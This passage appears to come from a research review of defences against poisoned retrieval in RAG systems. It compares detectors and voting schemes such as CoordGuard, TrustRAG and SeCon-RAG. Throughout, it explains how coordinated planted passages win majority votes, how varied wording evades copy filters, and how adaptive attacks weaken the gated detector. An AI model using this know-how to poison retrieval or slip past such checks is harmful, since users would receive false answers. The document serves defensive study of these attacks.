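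False alarms could be more common on simpler questions. All three datasets are built around questions that need several passages, so a model given clean passages should spread its attention across them. If one accurate passage out of five is enough to answer the question, attention should concentrate on that passage too. Short planted passages could also stand out because the formula divides by length.

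As with reworded queries, most warnings would be false if attacks were rare. D-SCAN's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of warnings that are correct, is 0.86 on 2Wiki. A detector that caught 86% of attacks and wrongly flagged 14% of clean cases would get that score. If 10 in 1,000 retrievals were poisoned, it would give about 9 correct warnings and 139 false ones.

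### Checking the documents against each other

Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, built a detector that works from text alone. Their "evaluation agent" checks each document for suspicious instructions, odd formatting, contradictions within the document, contradictions with other documents and an unusual embedding. It combines the results into a probability of poisoning, P, and calculates a trust score:

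T = 0.40F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P).

F measures how well the documents support the answer, and C measures how consistent they are with each other. A score below 0.5 counts as a warning. Since P can lower T by at most 0.25, the agent also reduces the whole score when P exceeds 0.70. For example, when P is 0.9, it lowers a score of 0.59 to 0.43.

On TruthfulQA with Llama 3.3 70B, the agent detected every document with an injected instruction, 53% of those with an added contradiction and 20% of those with misleading qualifiers. It detected none where the attacker had only swapped a name or number, as in the altered library page with 1931 in place of 1911. Each run had only about 15 poisoned cases, so the percentages are rough. With a mixture of attacks, AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.81 for three readers.

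These figures aren't directly comparable with D-SCAN's, because the attacks and datasets differ. The agent works with any reader and needs no labelled attacks, but its threshold needs adjusting for each reader. On a second dataset, FEVER, its accuracy at the default setting was 73%, lower than the 85% from trusting every answer. It also added about 15 seconds per question, mostly for NLI checks on an ordinary processor.

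Giri and colleagues say the agent missed swaps because they left no visible trace in the text. The collection may also have contributed, because each TruthfulQA document consisted of one question and its best answer, so a swapped name probably had no second document to contradict it. The NLI model also made detection harder because it gave contradiction scores of about 0.99 to both unrelated and contradictory texts. In a collection of 40 related rules on secure programming, the agent detected 58% of swaps, which Giri and colleagues credit to contradictions between documents, but only 29% of its warnings in that test were correct.

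## Experiments with coordinated false passages: when the attacker supplies the agreement

Giri and colleagues' detector relies partly on a second document to contradict the false one. An attacker who plants several passages can make the second document agree instead. How much this helps the attacker depends on how many of the planted passages reach the reader.

### A few passages out of millions

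A few planted passages can make up most of what a retriever gives the reader, even when the collection is very large. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, searched a copy of Wikipedia split into 21 million passages. Three planted passages would be about one seven-millionth of that collection. But an attacker writes them about the targeted question, so the retriever is likely to pick them. If all three reach a reader that gets five passages, they are 60% of its evidence.

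Li and colleagues used four runs of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions to measure how often planted passages reach the reader. Each question had three planted passages that supported the same false answer, and the reader received five passages per question. At least one planted passage reached the reader in 94.1% of cases, and all three did in 52.9%.

The set-up made retrieval easier for the attacker than it would normally be. The system selects 50 passages by keyword, then sorts them by vector similarity and keeps the top five, but in the main test the planted passages skipped the keyword stage. In a separate test they had to pass both stages, and the share of questions where at least one planted passage reached the reader fell to 76.6%, while the share where all three did fell to 19.9%. The attacks that got through were still nearly as effective. With no defence, the reader gave the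 attacker's answer to 57.6% of exposed questions (those where at least one planted passage reached the reader) in the main test and 51.3% in the stricter one. All the attack success rates from Li's experiments below are also percentages of exposed questions.

### When the false answer wins the vote

Li and colleagues then tested RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, the two defences that compare isolated answers. Attack success fell only from 57.6% to 51.2%, while accuracy without an attack fell from 32.8% to 21.6%, a loss of about a third of the correct answers.

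The two defences have identical scores because they gave the same answer to every question. When answers are short and either match or don't, both defences choose the answer that the most passages support. The experiment therefore tests a plain vote. It doesn't test RobustRAG's keywords or the NLI model that ReliabilityRAG uses to detect contradictions in longer text.

The results depend heavily on how many false passages reached the reader:

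| False passages among the five | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | not reported |
| 1 | 48.4% | 22.8% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 51.9% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 59.1% |

The columns aren't perfectly comparable. For the undefended reader, Li and colleagues kept the question and the clean passages fixed and changed only the number of false passages. For the vote, they grouped questions by how many false passages happened to be retrieved, so the groups may differ in difficulty. Still, the vote clearly helps against one false passage and does little or nothing against two or three.

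Three matching passages out of five will win any vote, but two can also win when the clean passages don't agree on another answer. Suppose two planted passages say the Marlow Street Library opened in 1931. Of the three clean passages, a newspaper report gives 1911, a history of the building gives 1904, when work began, and a visitor guide gives no date. The false answer wins with two votes, against one each for 1911 and 1904. Clean evidence was often this weak in the experiment, since the undefended reader answered only 32.8% of questions correctly even without an attack.

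None of this refutes either defence's certificates. As Li and colleagues point out, the certificates also depend on how well the clean passages agree. In the library example, "1911" has no lead, so a certificate would never have covered the question.

Voting works much better when the clean passages greatly outnumber the planted ones. In a single run with 20 retrieved passages and still only three planted, the vote cut attack success from 51.7% to 20.5%. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which looks for consensus in the reader's internal representations of the documents, reports attack success of at most 11% against two kinds of attack, across three readers and three datasets. One of its tests against the PoisonedRAG attack used a single poisoned document and varied the number retrieved from 8 to 18, which favours any consensus method.

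The keyword version of RobustRAG also did somewhat better in *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025; a different group from Zhou, Medina and Chawla). With Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, it cut attack success from 73% to 27% at a poisoning rate of 20%, from 93% to 46% at 40% and from 97% to 63% at 60%. The 20% figures match those for a single planted passage, so these rates probably mean one, two and three planted passages out of five. The defence still helped when most passages were poisoned, but at 60% only 23% of its answers were right.

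### Three models that read the same passages

Some systems take a vote among several language models instead of among several passages. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) screens new documents, re-ranks the retrieved ones, and finally takes a vote among models from three companies. Against the original PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions, the full system cut attack success from 79% to 1%.

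An attacker who had adapted to the document screen succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% when there was no defence. On HotpotQA the figures were 85% and 86%. The panel of models couldn't make up for the failed screen because all three models read the same passages. In the worst case, their agreement reached 0.96 out of 1 while the attack succeeded nearly 99% of the time. Mohanty and colleagues found that the panel agreed more when its answers were worse, and they conclude that independence comes from isolating the passages, as RobustRAG does, rather than from using different companies' models.

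They had also expected their defence to hold until half of the retrieved passages were false, but the limits they measured on three collections were 21%, 25% and 56%.

### CoordGuard: a tight cluster as a warning

Li and colleagues propose a defence, CoordGuard, that treats close agreement as suspicious. Planted passages have to resemble the question, or the retriever won't return them, and they tend to resemble each other because they support the same claim. CoordGuard looks for a group of passages that resemble both the question and each other. It uses only embeddings, so it doesn't need access to the reader model, correct answers or examples of attacks.

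It starts by giving each pair of passages a weight:

W_ij = S_ij × min(s_i, s_j),

where S_ij is the similarity between passages i and j, and s_i is the similarity of passage i to the question. Taking the minimum means that both passages have to be relevant for the pair to have a high weight. CoordGuard then compares each weight with the others in the same retrieved set:

Z_ij = (W_ij − median) ÷ MAD.

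MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a weight from the median. Pairs with Z above 1 are linked, and any passages joined by links form a group. Each group C gets a score:

Φ(C) = (average similarity within C) × (average similarity of C to the question) × ln(1 + size of C).

Suppose three planted passages about the library have a similarity of 0.90 to each other and 0.85 to the question. Two accurate passages have similarities of 0.80 and 0.78 to the question, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.75. The three planted pairs each have a weight of 0.765, and the other seven pairs have weights of 0.60 or 0.585. The median is 0.60 and the MAD is 0.015, so Z is 11 for the planted pairs and at most 0 for the rest. The planted passages form the only group, with a score of 0.90 × 0.85 × ln 4 = 1.06.

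Three accurate passages with the same similarities would get exactly the same score, because CoordGuard doesn't judge which claim is true.

CoordGuard has two modes. The always-filter mode removes the highest-scoring group whenever one exists. The gated mode removes it only if the score is unusually high compared with scores from clean retrievals, so the operator needs a sample of questions that nobody has attacked.

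### What CoordGuard stops and what it costs

The table gives results on Natural Questions with Qwen2.5-7B as the reader. Contriever and e5 are two models that produce the embeddings.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Vote among isolated answers | 21.6% | 51.2% |
| CoordGuard, always filter, e5 | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| CoordGuard, always filter, Contriever | 25.4% | 21.1% |
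| CoordGuard, gated, Contriever | 31.5% | 33.1% |

With e5, the always-filter mode stops most attacks but lowers clean accuracy by 13.6 points, losing about two in five of the right answers. The gated mode loses little or no clean accuracy but lets through twice as many attacks.

The always-filter mode acts on 92% of poisoned retrievals and 90% of clean ones, so knowing that it acted barely helps an operator tell whether a retrieval is poisoned. It acts this often because it normalises the weights using the median absolute deviation (MAD). By definition, at least half of the pairs lie one MAD or more from the median, and usually some of those lie above the median. A set of five passages will therefore nearly always contain a pair that stands out, even if the whole set is harmless.

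This mode removes about half of the five passages on average, and its effect depends on which ones it removes. Attack success was 13.8% with CoordGuard, compared with 46.9% on the same questions when the same number of passages were removed at random. The exact score matters less, since removing the largest group gave 14.4%.

CoordGuard is weakest against a single false passage, because a group needs at least two. When Li and colleagues kept the question and clean passages fixed, attack success in the always-filter mode was 21.3% with one false passage, 6.7% with two and 8.1% with three. Voting is weakest against several false passages that agree, but combining the two methods might reduce clean accuracy substantially, because each already lowers it by 11 points or more.

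The loss of clean accuracy comes mostly from questions with a single source. In 80% of the clean cases where CoordGuard made the answer worse, the group of passages it removed was the only support for the right answer. Near-duplicates accounted for 1%, so removing duplicates beforehand wouldn't help. On HotpotQA, where the evidence is usually spread over several articles, the always-filter mode cut attack success from 73.5% to 30.9% and lost only 1.6 points of clean accuracy. Attack success with the vote was 75.1%, so the vote had no benefit there.

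Stopping the attacker's answer doesn't mean that the reader finds the right one. Among questions where the attack had succeeded without a defence, filtering led to these results:

- 21.0% of the answers became correct.
- 12.2% were still the attacker's answer.
- 60.8% were some other wrong answer.
- 6.0% were refusals.

Refilling the empty places with lower-ranked passages raised the share of right answers to 40.2%, but the test was designed so that the lower ranks contained no planted passages. When Li and colleagues forced the deleted passages back into the pool, refilling raised attack success to 75.9%.

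The results held up on a newer reader, Qwen3.5-9B, where attack success was 52.8% without a defence, 47.7% with the vote and 14.5% with the always-filter mode. They also held up reasonably well when the attacker adapted to the score, which raised attack success in the always-filter mode from 18.0% to 21.9%. The gated mode was more vulnerable at its strictest setting, where the adapted attack cut the share of attacked questions on which CoordGuard acted from 33% to 13% and succeeded 50.5% of the time. Li and colleagues didn't test an attacker who optimises against the complete system, or any reader with more than 9 billion parameters.

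### How many alarms would be real

In the gated mode, CoordGuard can serve as an alarm for corrupted retrieval. One version sets the false alarm rate in advance, using the scores of 500 clean retrievals. For a new question with score A, it calculates

p = (1 + number of clean scores at least as high as A) ÷ 501

and raises an alarm if p is at most α. If 30 of the clean scores are at least as high, p is 31/501, or 0.062, which triggers an alarm at α = 0.10. With that setting and e5 embeddings, the gate acted on 51% of attacked questions and 10% of clean ones. Attack success was 32.5% and clean accuracy 30.8%.

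As with D-SCAN, though, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. Suppose an attacker has targeted 1% of the questions that users ask. Out of 10,000 questions, the operator would get these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 51 | 49 | 100 |
| Not attacked | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,041 | 8,959 | 10,000 |

Only 51 of the 1,041 alarms are real, or 4.9%. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 5.1 (the likelihood ratio), from 1:99 to about 1:19. The absence of an alarm isn't very informative either, since it lowers the probability of an attack only from 1% to 0.55%. For half of the alarms to be real, attackers would have to target about one question in six.

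A better embedding model is unlikely to fix this. Across seven embedding models, the score separated poisoned from clean retrievals with an AUROC of 0.657 to 0.740. Li and colleagues also found that models which make planted passages look more alike can also make harmless ones look more alike.

The low share of alarms that are real matters most if a person has to investigate each one. CoordGuard can instead remove the suspicious group automatically, so a false alarm only risks a worse answer. At this setting, clean accuracy fell by two points, which an operator who expects attacks might well accept. An operator could also limit the alarm to subjects that attackers are likely to target, where the share of attacked questions may be well above 1%.

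### TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG

TrustRAG also treats a tight cluster as suspicious, but it adds a second stage. In the first stage, it sorts the retrieved passages into two clusters by their embeddings and removes the denser one, unless word overlap suggests that the cluster includes clean passages. In the second stage, the reader model generates text about the question from its parametric knowledge, compares this text with the remaining passages, discards passages that seem wrong or irrelevant, and answers from whichever source it rates as more reliable.

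Si, Zhu and colleagues (*SeCon-RAG*, 2025) were concerned that filters like this remove too much useful text. In the first stage, their system deletes a document only if two tests both flag it. One test uses clusters of embeddings, and the other has a language model compare the document's entities and relations with those in ten documents that a person has verified as correct. In the second stage, the reader checks whether each remaining document fits the question, the other documents and its own knowledge.

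Both groups report excellent results. The table shows percentages for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions at the lowest and highest poisoning rates.

| Experiment and method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, 20% poisoned | Attack success, 20% | Accuracy, 100% poisoned | Attack success, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, no defence | 71.0 | 26.0 | 73.0 | 2.0 | 98.0 |
| Zhou and colleagues, TrustRAG | 82.0 | 82.0 | 9.0 | 83.0 | 2.0 |
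| Si and colleagues, no defence | 70.0 | 41.8 | 52.7 | 10.9 | 88.2 |
| Si and colleagues, TrustRAG | 84.0 | 79.1 | 10.9 | 79.1 | 0.0 |
| Si and colleagues, SeCon-RAG | 90.0 | 86.9 | 4.0 | 88.2 | 1.8 |

When 100% of the retrieved passages were false, the defended system still answered 83% of the questions correctly. Choosing among false passages can't produce that accuracy, so most of the right answers must have come from the reader model's parametric knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B answered 70% of these questions correctly without any passages. It is less clear how the defended system reached 83%.

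Li and colleagues tested TrustRAG against their own attack and got much weaker results. With the first stage alone, the attack succeeded 31.3% of the time and clean accuracy was 29.9%. Adding the second stage reduced attack success only slightly, to 27.0%, and lowered clean accuracy to 21.7%. In Zhou's experiment, adding the second stage had raised clean accuracy from 65% to 82%.

How much the readers already knew probably explains much of this difference. In one of Li's runs, the reader could answer only about 16% of the questions without retrieval, so asking it to check the passages against its memory would often replace good evidence with a bad guess. The two groups also used different readers, attacks and scoring rules. Li's setting is arguably more typical, because people usually use retrieval when the model doesn't know the answer.

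SeCon-RAG did worse in the re-run, with attack success of 40.7% on a set of questions where CoordGuard's always-filter mode had 15.3%. This may not be a fair test, because the two papers describe SeCon-RAG differently. Li and colleagues say it splits the passages into two clusters and keeps the more consistent one, which under a coordinated attack is often the planted group. Si and colleagues say their filter removes documents that cluster too tightly, which is nearly the opposite. Their paper isn't consistent, though, because its formula selects documents whose similarity to the centre of a cluster is below a threshold, which are the more distant ones.

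Li's description also leaves out the second stage, which seems to provide most of the protection. When Si and colleagues removed it from their own system, with Mistral-12B as the reader, attack success rose to 47% on Natural Questions and from 8% to 56% on HotpotQA with every passage poisoned. The re-run's 40.7% is close to those figures, so the re-run is weak evidence against the complete system, but it does suggest that the clustering step gives little protection alone. The HotpotQA result also has a problem. The reported accuracy without the second stage was 68%, which adds up to more than 100% with the 56% attack success rate, so some answers must have counted as both right and successfully attacked.

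In one test, TrustRAG took about twice as long as ordinary RAG, and RobustRAG took 12 times as long. SeCon-RAG is slower than TrustRAG and needs the verified documents. Both TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG depend on a reader model that already has knowledge of the subject, which it is least likely to have for a company's internal documents or recent news.

### Varied wording and near-identical copies

Planted passages that repeat each other word for word are easy to find, and a system can count them as one source. Lee and Kim tested how much varying the wording changes the outcome. They gave Qwen2.5-72B ten passages for each of 500 questions: six that supported the same false answer, two that supported the right one and two fillers. The six false passages were near-identical copies in one condition and varied in wording in the other.

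| Answer | Near-identical copies | Varied wording |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| The attacker's | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| Refusal | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Some other answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

Varied wording raised the share of attacker-chosen answers by 18.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15.4 to 22.4). One explanation is that the reader treats differently worded passages as separate sources but gives less weight to obvious copies. If so, readers apply something like a discount for shared origin, but it is based on wording, which an attacker controls. CAR would count all six passages in either condition, just enough to exceed its threshold.

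The near-identical copies still reduced accuracy. The reader was right slightly less often with copies than with varied passages, but its errors were mostly refusals and wrong answers other than the attacker's. An operator who measured only attack success would conclude that the copies were nearly harmless.

The size of the gap may partly depend on labelling. Lee and Kim found that in about a third of the groups at an earlier stage of construction, the planted passages mainly supported a different false answer from the one on record, and the researchers changed the record to match. It is unclear from the paper whether they made the same correction to the near-identical set. If they didn't, some of the 41.4% could be mislabelled successful attacks.

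The full benchmark tests five readers on 2,982 questions with varied passages. It compares clean retrieval, an attack in which the planted passages compete for the top ten places, and the fixed mix with six false passages out of ten. In the competitive attack, about four of the six planted passages reached the reader on average. The table shows results for two of the readers, as percentages.

| Reader and passages | Right | The attacker's | Refusal | Other |
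|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, clean | 46.7 | 1.2 | 20.4 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, competitive attack | 34.9 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, six of ten false | 18.9 | 21.2 | 36.0 | 23.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, clean | 44.9 | 0.5 | 27.0 | 27.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, competitive attack | 32.8 | 15.1 | 19.3 | 32.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, six of ten false | 18.4 | 21.0 | 19.5 | 41.0 |

Refusals and other wrong answers make up 47 to 66% of the output under attack. Lee and Kim emphasise this share, which attack success doesn't measure, but the attack didn't cause most of these answers. Their combined share was higher with clean retrieval for all five readers, at 52 to 71%. Part of the reason is that the strict exact match scoring counts a correct answer in the wrong form as some other answer.

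Refusals are also an unreliable warning. Every reader refused less often in the competitive attack. When six of the ten passages were false, four of the five readers refused more often, but GPT-OSS-120B refused less often. Some of that model's many other wrong answers are an artefact of the test, because it ran out of space before finishing its response to 14 to 23% of the questions.

### Filters for similar passages and reworded questions

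A filter that compares the words in each pair of passages caught all of the near-identical groups in Lee and Kim's test and none of the varied ones. A filter that compares embeddings, with a similarity threshold of 0.95, flagged 85.8% of the varied groups, but it also flagged 1.8% of harmless pairs of passages on the same topic. Ten retrieved passages contain 45 pairs, so if all ten were harmless and on the same topic, this filter would flag an average of 0.8 pairs per question.

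The same table reports a result of 100% for paraphrased queries on both kinds of group, but it is unclear what this figure measures. The caption and the text present it as the share of groups that the method flagged, which would make rewording the question a perfect detector. But the criterion in the row is "retain ≥1 sybil" (a sybil is a planted passage). Read literally, this would mean that at least one planted passage was still among the results after every rewording, and so that rewording failed completely.

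The literal reading is more plausible. Only someone who already knows which passages are false can check whether one remains, so an operator couldn't use the criterion to flag anything. The literal reading also fits the original PoisonedRAG experiments, in which, according to Mohanty and colleagues, attacks still succeeded 79 to 93% of the time after the system had reworded the question. The paper doesn't define the measure anywhere else, so this remains an inference. Even on the favourable reading, the row has no false alarm rate, and a method that flagged every question would also score 100%.

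Li and colleagues don't settle the matter either. Their paraphrase condition is one of several variations on the attack, so it appears to reword the planted passages, not the question. CoordGuard detected the passages in this condition more easily than the standard ones, with an AUROC of 0.926.

### From benchmarks to search assistants

These experiments used benchmark questions and test collections, not traffic from a working search assistant. Li and colleagues used offline copies of public datasets. Lee and Kim note that their fixed mix of passages measures how a reader resolves a conflict, not how well an attack would work on a deployed system.

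Bad passages reach users of deployed products. Zhou and colleagues cite Google's AI search results, which suggested putting glue on pizza, and a case where ChatGPT retrieved compromised code from GitHub and a user lost $2,500. They don't report how many sources supported the bad answer in either case, or whether the systems would have repeated it if the question were reworded. The incidents therefore don't help estimate how well an agreement signal would have worked.

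The benchmark figures may not transfer to such a system, because they change a lot with the details of retrieval. The vote did much better with 20 passages than with five, but CoordGuard's always-filter mode removed an average of 15.8 of the 20, which cut clean accuracy from 20.4% to 12.1%. Li and colleagues recommend recalibrating the gate after any change to the retriever, the embedding model, the collection or the number of passages. A search engine that constantly indexes new pages could need almost continuous recalibration.

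A web search may also return more harmless clusters than Wikipedia does. When dozens of news sites publish the same agency report, their pages are relevant, closely related and in agreement, so CoordGuard would probably give them a high score.
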